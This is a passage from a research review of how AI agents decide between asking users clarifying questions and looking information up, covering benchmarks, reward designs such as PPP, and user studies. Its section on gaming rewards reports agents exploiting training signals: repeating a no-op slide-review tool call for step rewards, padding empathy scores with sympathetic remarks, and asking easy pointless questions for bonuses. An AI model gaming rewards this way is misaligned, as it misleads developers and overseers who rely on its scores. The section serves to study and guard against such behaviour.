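Trinh and colleagues then wrote detailed guidance on when and how to ask, and gave the agents a second tool for asking questions alongside the built-in one. The agents used the new tool much more effectively. The researchers suspect this was because training and prompts had restricted how the agents used the built-in tool but not the new one.

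The first version of the guidance told agents to ask about what they could not resolve from the codebase, so an agent could skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer. The researchers replaced this with a rule against inference, under which "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". Claude Code's pass@3 rose by 22% after the change, while Codex's did not improve. The 22% must be a relative gain, equal to less than three percentage points, since Claude Code's best result in the study was about 15%.

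Codex responded to a different instruction, which combined the strict rule with phrases such as "MUST ask" and a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't. Codex's pass@3 rose from 0.073 to 0.533, and its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. With the same text, Claude Code reached only 0.120 and asked 0.9 more questions. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code weighs even a forceful instruction against its own inferences. An instruction that helped one agent could make another worse, and they recommend that developers tune such guidance separately for each harness.

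### Would a ban on inference help in ordinary work?

In HiL-Bench, the sixth criterion guarantees that the environment never answers a blocker. Any inference that Claude Code drew from the code about a blocker was therefore unfounded, and a rule against such inferences could only help its pass rate. The gain from the strict rule shows that Claude Code was wrongly treating blockers as resolved and that an instruction can prevent some of these errors. It isn't evidence that agents should stop answering their own questions, because the experiment doesn't measure how much the rule would hurt performance where the code does contain the answer.

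In the Tool Decathlon, by contrast, the agent can always work out from the environment what the user meant. An agent that followed the strict rule would have to ask how to format the Week3 sheet instead of copying the format of the earlier sheets, which would irritate the user in an office.

Li and colleagues counted airline and retail steps and found that the environment could supply most of the missing information. An agent that asked the customer for all of that information would be unusable. The HiL-Dynamics rule is narrower because it targets implicit answers, so an agent can still read a plainly stated fact. But much of what agents look up, including most coding conventions, is implicit.

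Some gaps don't need an answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Sehwag, 2026) removed details from ordinary tasks, ran agents on the altered versions, and sorted the 285 altered tasks by how far the agents' final results diverged, from "outcome-critical" to "benign". HiL-Bench includes only critical blockers, so asking about a benign gap can't lower an agent's pass rate, though it can lower its precision score.

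A fair test needs a set of tasks that includes both missing details the agent can find and missing details only the user can supply. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides one for agents that operate a simulated iPhone. It has 130 tasks in 26 apps and a fictional owner with 3,051 recorded activities. Each missing detail is either inferable from those records or "ask-only". If the owner writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of people. The simulated owner answers only what the agent asks.

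The table shows five of the seven models. The last two columns correspond to recall and precision in HiL-Bench, except that repeated questions also lower precision here.

| Model | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Ask-only details it asked about | Requests for information that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
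| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |

Agents did much better on details they could infer than on those only the owner knew, mainly because they asked so little. Even Claude Opus 5 asked about fewer than half of the details only the owner knew. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of them but got 39% right, so it must have guessed many correctly by luck, even though the designers tried to choose values that differed from the apps' defaults. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the information the agents did request was unnecessary.

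Ning and colleagues also added a separate clarification phase. The agents then asked many more questions, found more of the ask-only details and completed more tasks correctly, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary. The main lesson of HiL-Dynamics therefore partly holds when some answers are in the records. Pushing agents to ask more still improves results, but the user also gets more needless questions, a problem that HiL-Dynamics couldn't fully measure.

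iPrefBench doesn't test whether an agent would look for the owner's habits on its own, because every agent receives the complete activity history at the start. An agent that has to search for old reservations might do worse on the inferable details, and might ask about some of them for lack of a thorough search.

Agents can ask for information that is already in the request. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with different kinds of simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 24% were about one the user had left out, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. In information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases.

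Agents asked more often when the task was to carry out an action. They asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to get permission, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. A raw count of questions would therefore overstate how good these agents are at clarification.

### What people leave out of their answers

All these benchmarks use simulated people, and the one in HiL-Bench is unusually helpful. It gives a complete, exact and correct answer to any question that is specific enough. A real colleague would often be more forgiving of a broad question but less reliable in answering a precise one.

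Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured part of this difference. In the study's 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses, a human operator knows facts that are missing from both the request and the records. The study ran 79 sessions with 19 participants. When the agent proposed a wrong plan because it lacked one of these facts, people's replies left out that fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

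An agent that does well in HiL-Bench may therefore do worse with people, because one question won't always get the answer. It may have to compare the reply with what it still needs and ask again. It also can't treat a user's lack of objections to a draft as approval. In the report example, a user who reads the draft and replies "looks good, but shorten the introduction" may not have noticed the disputed figure.

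Simulated users can be wrong in other ways too. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents averaged 0.14 in cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the others. HiL-Bench avoids this problem because its simulated human can only return a prepared answer or a refusal. Zhou instead used the recorded sessions to adjust a simulated operator until its replies were more like those of real people.

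Zhou's tasks also test whether agents ask about facts that would change the best plan. For each task, an optimization program identifies which of the operator's facts would do so, and the operator also knows similarly worded facts that would not. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. The models evidently detected that information was missing, but they chose their questions only slightly better than if they had ignored the effect on the plan.

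## Training experiments: rewarding agents for asking only what they cannot find

Agents told to ask more questions also ask more needless ones. Training offers finer control because the reward can depend on what the agent asks as well as how often. Early experiments made little use of this and applied the same penalty to almost every question.

### A fixed charge for every question

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot in a simulated house to ask for help. The robot got a short instruction, such as "Grab the fork", and could ask where an object was, what it looked like or which way to turn. A program that knew the whole layout of the house answered. The model that chose the questions earned 1 point when the robot finished the task. It lost 0.01 for each step the robot took, 0.05 for each question, and 0.1 for a question the program couldn't answer, such as one about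 an object unrelated to the task.

In one example, the robot asked "Where is the fork?" when it only had to turn around to see the fork on the countertop behind it. The penalty was 0.05, the same as for a question it could not have answered by looking. The robot did have some reason to compare looking with asking, because each step also carried a penalty. A question was penalized as much as five steps, so asking was better if it saved more than five steps of searching.

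In rooms it hadn't seen during training, the robot completed 33.6% of tasks and asked 0.71 questions per task. A robot that couldn't ask questions completed 18.3%. In another version, Gao and colleagues cut the penalty for asking to 0.002 and let the robot ask after every step instead of every fifth. It then asked 21.39 questions per task, probably because of both changes, but nearly all of the added questions were useless, and its success rate rose only to 34.7%.

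Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, removed the penalty for asking questions. They took writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields and hid the usual procedure and the required format from the model, which could ask a simulated user up to five questions. Each question whose answer drew on the hidden text earned 1 point. The trained model's questions led to documents that met 65% of the requirements, compared with 50% before training. The model had no files to inspect, so it couldn't ask the user for something it might have looked up. The same reward would give a coding agent a point for asking "Where is this function defined?" if the user knew the answer, even though the agent could have searched the code.

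### PPP: charging for the user's effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the penalty for asking a question depend on how much work it takes the user to answer. Their method, PPP, rewards productivity (a good answer), proactivity (questions that are easy for the user) and personalization (following the user's preferences about how to interact). They trained agents on a coding task, in which the agent reads a bug report and lists the functions that need changing, and a research task, in which it answers a question by searching a collection of documents.

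The original requests were complete, so Sun and colleagues had a language model make them vague by keeping at most one key detail. The average bug report shrank from 194 words to 11. One research question originally described a teenager reported missing several times between 2014 and 2018. The vague version was only a question about what color shirt "they" were last seen wearing when they went missing in 2018. A user simulator had the original request and answered the agent's questions from it.

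The simulator also sorted each question by the effort of answering it:

- Low effort: the answer is in the original request, so the user already has it in mind.
- Medium effort: the answer isn't there, and the user thinks about it before replying "I don't know".
- High effort: the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code.

In the coding task, a question is high effort if answering it takes code inspection or debugging. The agent has the same code and the tools to search it, so asking such a question gives the user work that the agent should do itself. In the research task, Sun and colleagues separate the user's preferences and the scope of the question from information the agent should retrieve itself. High-effort questions are therefore close to avoidable questions, but the simulator classifies questions by kind and doesn't check whether the agent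 could have found the answer.

The total reward is the score for the answer plus a question reward and a preference reward. The question reward is 0.05 if all of the agent's questions are low effort. Each medium-effort question subtracts 0.1 and each high-effort question subtracts 0.5.

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the same vague bug report, and the user has no preferences about how to interact. In run A, it inspects the code and asks which error message the user saw. In run B, it asks the same question and also where the function is. In run C, it asks nothing. The answer is scored by F1, which combines the share of the right functions that the agent listed with the share of its listed functions that were right.

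| Run | Questions | Answer (F1) | Question reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One low-effort | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| B | One low-effort, one high-effort | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −1.25 |
| C | None | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the average total (0.43) from each total and dividing by the standard deviation (0.18). The result is called the advantage. Training makes the agent's behavior in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It therefore makes the behavior in run A more likely, makes the behavior in run B less likely despite its better answer, and hardly changes the likelihood of the behavior in run C.

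If only the answer counted, the advantages would be about 0.19 for A, 1.12 for B and −1.31 for C. Training would then encourage the agent to ask where the function is, because information from the user raises the score as much as information from a file, and asking carries no penalty. When Sun and colleagues removed the question reward, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions during training. They describe this agent as "lazy and unfocused".

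A penalty of 0.5 nearly bans asking. To match run A, run B would need an F1 of 1.15, and the maximum is 1. The penalty is reasonable if the agent could have found the function. But the agent loses the same 0.5 if it has searched properly and found nothing, even though asking is then correct.

The formula also has a less obvious weakness because it limits each total to between 0 and 1 before comparing the attempts. If a run has an F1 of 0.4, one high-effort question brings its total down to 0, and further questions can't lower it any more. The 0.05 bonus doesn't help a perfect answer, whose total is already 1.

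### What PPP training changed

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model and tested it on vague requests. The proactivity score is the percentage of sessions that required at most low effort from the user. A session also fails if the agent asks nothing and gets the answer wrong, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

| Reward used in training | Coding: answer (F1) | Coding: proactivity | Research: answer | Research: proactivity |
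|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Answer only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Answer and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| All three (PPP) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

PPP raised the coding proactivity score from 43.70 to 75.55, while training without the question reward lowered it to 37.75. The agent's coding answers were about as good as with the answer reward alone, so the main benefit was less work for the user. In the research task, the question reward added only about 3 points of proactivity, measured on 100 test questions.

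The trained agent asked at least one question in every session with a vague coding request, up from half before training. In the research task, the figure rose from 51% to 85%. The agent still seldom asked when the request was precise. Sun and colleagues see this as a sign that it had learned to recognize ambiguity, but it may have learned a simpler cue, such as length, since an 11-word bug report is easy to tell from a 194-word one. A harder test would use long, detailed requests with one important detail missing, like those in HiL-Bench.

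In at least one case, the agent behaved the way the reward is meant to encourage. A user reported a confusing error after removing a column from a table of measurements. The agent spent more than a dozen turns trying to reproduce the error and failed, so it asked which sequence of operations had caused it. The user replied that they had first changed a setting for required columns, and the agent then fixed the bug. PPP directly rewards trying before asking for only one of the 12 types of user in training, the one who wants the agent to ask only when it is really stuck.

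Sun and colleagues chose the penalties after preliminary runs. With no penalties or bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and 51% of them were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. With both penalties and the bonus, the agent asked 1.10 questions, 93% of them good. But the number of good questions per session fell from 2.39 with neither to 1.02 with both. Sun and colleagues don't report answer scores for these runs, so it isn't clear whether asking fewer good questions made the answers worse.

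After training only on finding functions, the agent also got better at fixing bugs from vague reports, and its success rate on 100 tasks rose from 29% to about 36%. With precise reports, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. This drop is small enough to be due to chance, but a developer whose users mostly write complete requests would gain little from this training and might see slightly worse results.

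### HiL-Bench: one charge for any useless question

PPP's answer score already gives the agent some reason to ask good questions. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues trained agents with a reward based only on their questions. The agent gains 0.3 for a question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker. At the end of the task, it also gains a reward equal to the share of blockers it has resolved.

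The table compares what a question costs or earns under three of these rewards.

| Question | DialFRED | PPP | HiL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has the answer | −0.05 | +0.05 once, if all questions are like this | +0.3, plus a share of the final reward |
| The user can't answer | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The agent could have looked it up | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

HiL-Bench penalizes an avoidable question as much as any other useless one. It also doesn't answer the question, so the agent still has to look for the information. Withholding the answer may discourage avoidable questions more than the penalty does, because asking them never saves the agent any work.

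The penalty is low compared with the reward for finding a blocker. In a task with four blockers, each one is worth 0.55 (0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the extra coverage). A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new blocker. An agent that asked 20 questions to resolve all four would still get a reward of 0.6, compared with zero for an agent that asked nothing. Real users would find that many questions unbearable.

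Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model separately on database and coding tasks, using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing in each domain. Precision, recall and pass rates all improved. Training in either domain also improved Ask-F1 in the other. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve.

The transfer between the two kinds of task is encouraging, but every task in HiL-Bench has three to five blockers and the same kind of simulated human, so an agent could score well just by learning to ask a few specific questions each time. The gain in precision suggests that the trained agent learned more than this. Still, the training tasks included no request that was already complete, whereas PPP mixed in one precise request for every 12 vague ones. An agent trained only on tasks with blockers might look for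 something to ask about even when nothing is missing.

### Which questions users can answer

An agent can be right that it needs information from outside the code and still ask the user for something they don't have. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied this using bug reports from which they had removed some information. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Good questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error trace. Questions about the program's inner workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?", usually failed.

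Whether the user can answer a question is separate from whether the agent can find the answer itself. Asking about the middleware order is a poor question on both counts, because the user may not know and a coding agent could probably read it from the code. "Which Python version?" counts as answerable, but an agent running on the user's own computer could find out with one command. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't have to deal with this overlap, because their model wrote all its questions from the report alone, before another agent started work on the code.

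They trained the model, CLARITI, with a reward that averages four scores for each set of questions:

1. Non-redundancy: the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity: the share that aren't close copies of other questions, including those for other reports.
3. Answerability: the share that the user could answer from the full report.
4. Relevance: how much the type of information asked for tends to help the agent fix the bug.

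Question sets that fail an early test get no reward, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by scoring well later. The relevance weights come from 700 shortened reports. Missing error messages and traces were most strongly associated with failure and got a weight of 0.34, while references to outside material got 0.065. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information users most often leave out isn't the most useful, but their table and text are inconsistent about which type that is.

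The coding agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs when given the shortened reports and 41.6% when given the full ones. With answers to CLARITI's questions, it fixed 36.8%, about the same as the 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, although CLARITI asked fewer questions per report (3.0 versus 5.1). When CLARITI was trained without the answerability score, the agent fixed only 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34% without the score, so clutter is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

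The training still fell short, because the 37% also means that nearly two of CLARITI's three questions asked for information that the user couldn't give or had already given. Real users would notice these questions even if the agent eventually fixed the bug.

### When searching should cost something

A reward that penalizes questions to the user but not searches can lead an agent to search too much. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied excessive searching in agents that answer factual questions with a search tool. When the reward depended only on the answer, the agent soon searched on almost every question, including those it could have answered from memory. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

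The obvious remedy is a fixed charge per search, but this made things worse. The agent gave up searches that it needed, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. Tang and colleagues therefore let the agent try each question several times with search and several times without, and set the charge by comparing the results:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search costs something.
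- If only attempts with search succeed, the agent can make as many free searches as the shortest successful attempt needed. Further searches cost something.
- If the results are unclear, searches are free.

The penalties apply only when the final answer is fully correct and the agent has already learned to search well. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this approach reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, while the most accurate competing method reached 43.6% with 1.89. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same competing method was slightly more accurate (49.8% against 48.7%) but made more than twice as many searches.

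Tang and colleagues repeat the comparison throughout training because the agent's abilities change. In one run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Accuracy was 3 points lower when they made the comparison only once, before training. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which a single attempt without tools determines whether the agent loses reward for searching.

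Some developers have the opposite problem, which is that an agent may use its tools too little. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a research agent a positive reward only if it has made at least two successful tool calls, because otherwise it might learn to answer from memory. A model may remember a historical date, but it has never seen the layout of last month's report. If a penalty for tool calls discourages an agent from opening that file, it has to ask the user or guess.

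In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search better without penalizing any of its actions. They stopped a run partway, tried eight different search queries from that point, and trained the model to prefer those that led to more of the required evidence. The training used factual questions and involved no customers. In a simulated shop, it raised the model's success rate from about 13% to 33%. A model 15 times larger completed 17% to 19% of the same tasks.

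In one case, a customer wanted different boots in an order but had forgotten the order number and the email address on the account. Before training, the agent asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. The trained agent found the account from the customer's name and zip code, then the order, and then the right boots. Customers replied about 1.7 fewer times per conversation with the trained agent than with the larger model, though not clearly fewer than with the same model before training. The shop test had only 25 tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain, but it suggests that some avoidable questions come from poor searching rather than a lack of restraint.

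The comparison in *SAAS* could also help identify avoidable questions. A developer could let an agent try each task with and without its ask tool. If the agent often succeeds without the tool, its questions were probably avoidable, and if it succeeds only with the tool, it needed the user. Unlike PPP's simulator, this would test whether the agent could find the answer. But the agent could also succeed without the tool by guessing the user's preference, so the missing preferences would have to be too specific to guess, as HiL-Bench's blockers are. The comparison would also take many more training runs.

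### How agents can game these rewards

An agent games a reward when it raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. Rewards that add several parts together are especially easy to game. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward combined correctness with four measures of good behavior, including low cost and little repetition. After about 1,300 training steps, its behavior scores were still rising, but its accuracy had started to fall. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent improved its formatting while its accuracy stalled. Rewarding formatting only when the answer was correct solved the problem.

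Tang and colleagues use the same safeguard, but PPP doesn't. Its 0.05 bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so an agent could earn it by asking one easy, pointless question per session. The bonus is small, which limits the damage. In HiL-Bench, an agent could earn its entire reward by collecting answers and ignoring them, although the higher pass rates show that the trained agents used at least some of what they learned.

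A reward for looking things up can fail in the same way. The agent in *Learning to Present* (2026) made slides and received 0.01 for every successful step. It learned to call a tool for reviewing the slides over and over, because the call always succeeded and changed nothing. Opening a file also succeeds and changes nothing, so a bonus for each file opened would probably produce an agent that keeps opening files it doesn't need. The two required tool calls in *Rufus-Air* are harder to exploit, but an agent could still make two useless searches and then answer from memory.

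Agents can also earn rewards with questions that are easy to answer but useless. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a model that asks for a build's exit code after reading that the build failed with exit code 1. The user can answer, so the question would score well without a penalty for redundancy. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), a medical agent in early training repeated sympathetic remarks that raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information. The researchers read roughly 50 high-scoring conversations a day to catch such habits, which are easy to overlook when relying on automatic scores.

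Agents that stop asking are harder to catch, because they seem competent until their answers turn out to be wrong. In PPP, a run without questions loses no question reward. Suppose a question would raise F1 from 0.44 to 0.60, as in run A. The agent gains 0.21 if the simulator labels the question low effort and loses 0.34 if it labels it high effort, so the agent does better to stay silent when the chance of a high-effort label is above about 38%. For a question that would raise F1 by only 0.02, the threshold is about 13%. Penalties can therefore suppress useful questions when the agent can't predict how the simulator will label them.

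PPP's preliminary runs also support this, since penalties for asking, used alone, cut good questions from 2.39 to 0.72 per session. PPP's proactivity score penalizes an agent that asks nothing and gets the answer wrong, but in the training reward the only penalty for this is the lower F1. CLARITI also sometimes asked nothing. In one case this was sensible, because all of GPT-5's questions about the same bug were unanswerable.

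A bonus for asking has to go to the right questions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes an attempt to train agents with simulated users who leave things out of their replies. The agent received a bonus of 0.1 for asking about missing information or otherwise repairing the conversation. The bonus made a difference in only 6.6% of the groups of attempts that the training compared, and 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the user's opening message. The agent therefore had little chance to learn when to ask. Simply telling it to ask more made it ask five times as often after an incomplete reply, with no change in success.

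### What simulated users leave out

PPP's simulated users have nothing else to do, and the agent gets a bonus for a low-effort question even if a real user would have to leave a meeting to answer it. The effort labels also ignore what a particular user knows. The maintainer of a program may know where a function is without looking, while someone who reported a bug last month may have forgotten the error message. PPP includes simulated experts who can answer technical questions, but a question that requires code inspection carries the same 0.5 penalty with them as with anyone else.

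The labels also vary with the model that plays the user. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5-Nano and then tested it with four other simulators. Its F1 stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.85 with GPT-4o to 89.45 with GPT-5. This variation makes it hard to estimate how much effort the agent would save a person. When programmers tried the agent, it asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model, even though it had been trained to avoid them.

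Simulated users also give the agent a false idea of which questions are worth asking. When Gao and colleagues made DialFRED's answering program ignore half of the questions about where things were, the share of the robot's questions that were about location fell from 65% to 47% during training. The agent's questions thus come to depend on what its simulated user will answer, as well as on what the agent needs to know. PPP's simulated user can always supply whatever was in the original request, and CLARITI's has exactly the information in the full bug report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than that. An agent trained with such simulated users has little reason to learn what to do when a person who should know the answer has forgotten it or gets it wrong.

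## User studies and usage records: what avoidable questions cost people

How much a question burdens a user depends on what they are doing when it arrives, how long the agent waits for the answer, and whether they think the agent should have known it already.

### What a question costs

An avoidable question can take the user longer to answer than a search would have taken the agent, because the user may have to open the same file the agent would have read. The question also interrupts whatever the user was doing, and if they are away, the work may stop until they return. A user who sees that the answer was easy to find may trust the agent less and check more of its work.

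In the model by Wang and colleagues, a question burdens the user with an interruption as soon as the agent sends it, and with the work of answering only if the user replies. If the agent withdraws the question before the user replies, it has therefore still interrupted them.

When one person runs several agents, a question from one can also delay the answer to another. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that are both waiting for the same person to answer a question. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the person is available half the time and answers one question per period, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. So if the time zone was already in the project's settings, asking about it may also delay the agent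 with the discount question.

The user can also give a wrong answer. In one case from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant, and four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026. The website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. An agent that worked from the original request without asking succeeded.

If the agent forgets the answer, the user has to give it again, which is part of the burden Li and colleagues had in mind when they built MemPABench.

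### What looking and guessing cost

Searching for missing information takes time and computing, and it adds material to the model's context that may be irrelevant. The time is usually short. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had recorded with their coding agents. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, including all its searches and edits. There is less evidence about the effect of irrelevant material, though PROUR did slightly better with a cap on its routing decisions, perhaps because extra checking interfered with the task.

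Users lose patience with agents that do too much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 occasions when people interrupted Claude Code. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing more than the user wanted.

The harm from a wrong conclusion varies far more. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of these, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% involved easily reversed damage, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

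Most coding mistakes therefore do little harm, but the same may not be true of other agents' mistakes. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Tang and colleagues also warn that many mistakes didn't spread because the developers were watching and corrected them, so an unattended agent could do more harm.

### A worked comparison

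The numbers in this example are invented. An agent needs a fact that it can look up in 20 seconds, and the lookup gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the agent asks instead, the user sees the question after 40 minutes, takes two minutes to answer it correctly, and needs another five to get back to their own work. The task isn't urgent, so each minute of delay counts as a tenth of a minute of the user's time.

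If the lookup is wrong, the user needs either five minutes to fix the mistake (for example, a wrong heading in a draft) or ten hours (for example, letters sent to the wrong customers). The table gives the average time the user spends, in minutes.

| Cost | Look, cheap error | Look, expensive error | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Interruption | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Delay | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4.2 |
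| Errors (5% of the repair time) | 0.25 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.28 | 30.03 | 11.2 |

Counting the time spent repairing errors, looking takes about one-fortieth as long as asking for the heading, but almost three times as long for the letters. The two take equal time when an error takes about 3 hours and 45 minutes to repair. If the lookup were right only 80% of the time, that break-even point would fall to 56 minutes.

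If the agent lost no time waiting, because the user replied immediately or it had 40 minutes of other work to do, the question would take up 7.2 minutes. Asking would then be better for any error that took more than about 2 hours and 25 minutes to repair.

For the letters, the agent does best to look the fact up and then ask the user to confirm it. If confirming takes 15 seconds and the user notices any mistake, the total falls to about 9.3 minutes. The reduction is small because the interruption and the delay remain, and they make up most of the total.

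The table does not cover trust. A user who has answered ten questions about information already in the files may not read the eleventh carefully, and that could be the one about the letters.

A good policy sometimes asks more questions than it has to. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent still has other work to do and has an even chance of finding the missing detail in the records. It should search first unless it can withdraw a question after asking it. In that case, it should ask at once, work while the person answers, and search if the person is away. Compared with searching first, this raises the chance that the person will have to answer, from 50% to 75%, but slightly lowers the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finishes sooner.

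### Which questions people find tiring

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), the cost of a question to the user depends on how hard it is to read and whether it was worth asking. A language model rates readability r from 0 to 20 and value v from 0 to 10. The value is high only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't retrieve it with its tools, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The cost of a question is then

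1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Suppose two questions are equally easy to read, with r = 18. One asks a customer to confirm the only order on their account (value 1), and the other asks them to approve a replacement product (value 9). The burden on the customer is 2.0 for the first question and 1.2 for the second.

Two professional annotators then compared pairs of conversations without seeing these scores. In 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher calculated cost more tiring in 75% of the judgments that weren't ties. The value rating alone predicted their choice almost as well (73.6%), while question length was little better than chance (56.7%). In another 60 pairs where the number of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

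This experiment is the most direct evidence that people mind avoidable questions more than necessary ones, but it comes from only two people, who read conversations with simulated customers. They weren't interrupted and didn't have to wait, so the experiment covers the annoyance of a pointless question but not the effects of interruption or delay.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the burden on users. The first, capping questions at one, two or three per task, reduced it by 73%, 52% and 36%, but the agents lost 51%, 29% and 20% of what they had gained by asking. In the second, the model reviewed each question against the user's earlier answers and its own tool results. Under the same caps, this review reduced the burden by another 13% and used about 15,000 more tokens per session. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable.

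In a shopping test, however, the review sometimes blocked a necessary question because it wrongly treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by requiring evidence for each decision to block a question.

### PPP's agent with real programmers

After training their agent with PPP's penalties for burdensome questions, Sun and colleagues tested it with 33 people who had programming experience, using bugs from SWE-Bench Verified. Participants worked with one of three unnamed agents: the PPP-trained agent, the same model before training, or GPT-5. They answered the agent's questions, asked for any changes they wanted, and filled out a questionnaire at the end. Each agent worked on the same 100 bugs, for 300 sessions in total.

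The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents. Participants rated the number of questions "about right" in 79% of the trained agent's sessions, and often complained that the other agents asked too few. The average overall score was 3.75 for the trained agent, 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5.

The trained agent solved about as many problems as the untrained one (71% against 70%), so its higher score probably reflects how it dealt with people. GPT-5 solved 85% but scored only 0.04 points higher than the trained agent. These programmers seem to have valued good questions enough to make up for much of the trained agent's lower solve rate.

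Some users also complained that the trained agent's questions were too general, too numerous or repetitive, and that it sometimes went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. It asked more high-effort questions than either of the other agents, although it had asked almost none throughout its simulated training. It also asked more low-effort questions, so part of the increase comes from asking more overall. Sun and colleagues also attribute the increase to a gap between the simulator's estimates of effort and people's own.

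Questions were unusually easy to answer in this study because participants could see the full bug description and the correct fix. They earned $5 per task, or about $30 an hour, which implies sessions of around ten minutes, and working with the agent was their only task during that time. The study supports asking more questions when a programmer is already working with the agent, but it can't show how the same programmer would react to a question in the middle of other work.

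### Interruptions and short waits

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2008 study of interruptions at work by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, *The cost of interrupted work: more speed and stress*. If people make up for an interruption by hurrying, counting only the lost minutes will understate the burden on them. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues timed how long people take to get back to work after an agent's question, so the five minutes in the worked comparison could be much too high or too low.

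Waiting for an agent also breaks up people's attention, even if it asks nothing. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) studies pauses too short to start something else. The researchers interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, then built a side window that shows comments on what the agent is deciding as it works. In a test with 16 people, participants switched away from their main task less often and felt less distracted with the window.

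The window also helped participants notice what they had left out of their requests. An agent can therefore show the user a gap without stopping to ask, at least while the user is watching. But comments that came too often, or ran too far ahead of the agent's work, added to participants' mental load.

### How often deployed agents ask

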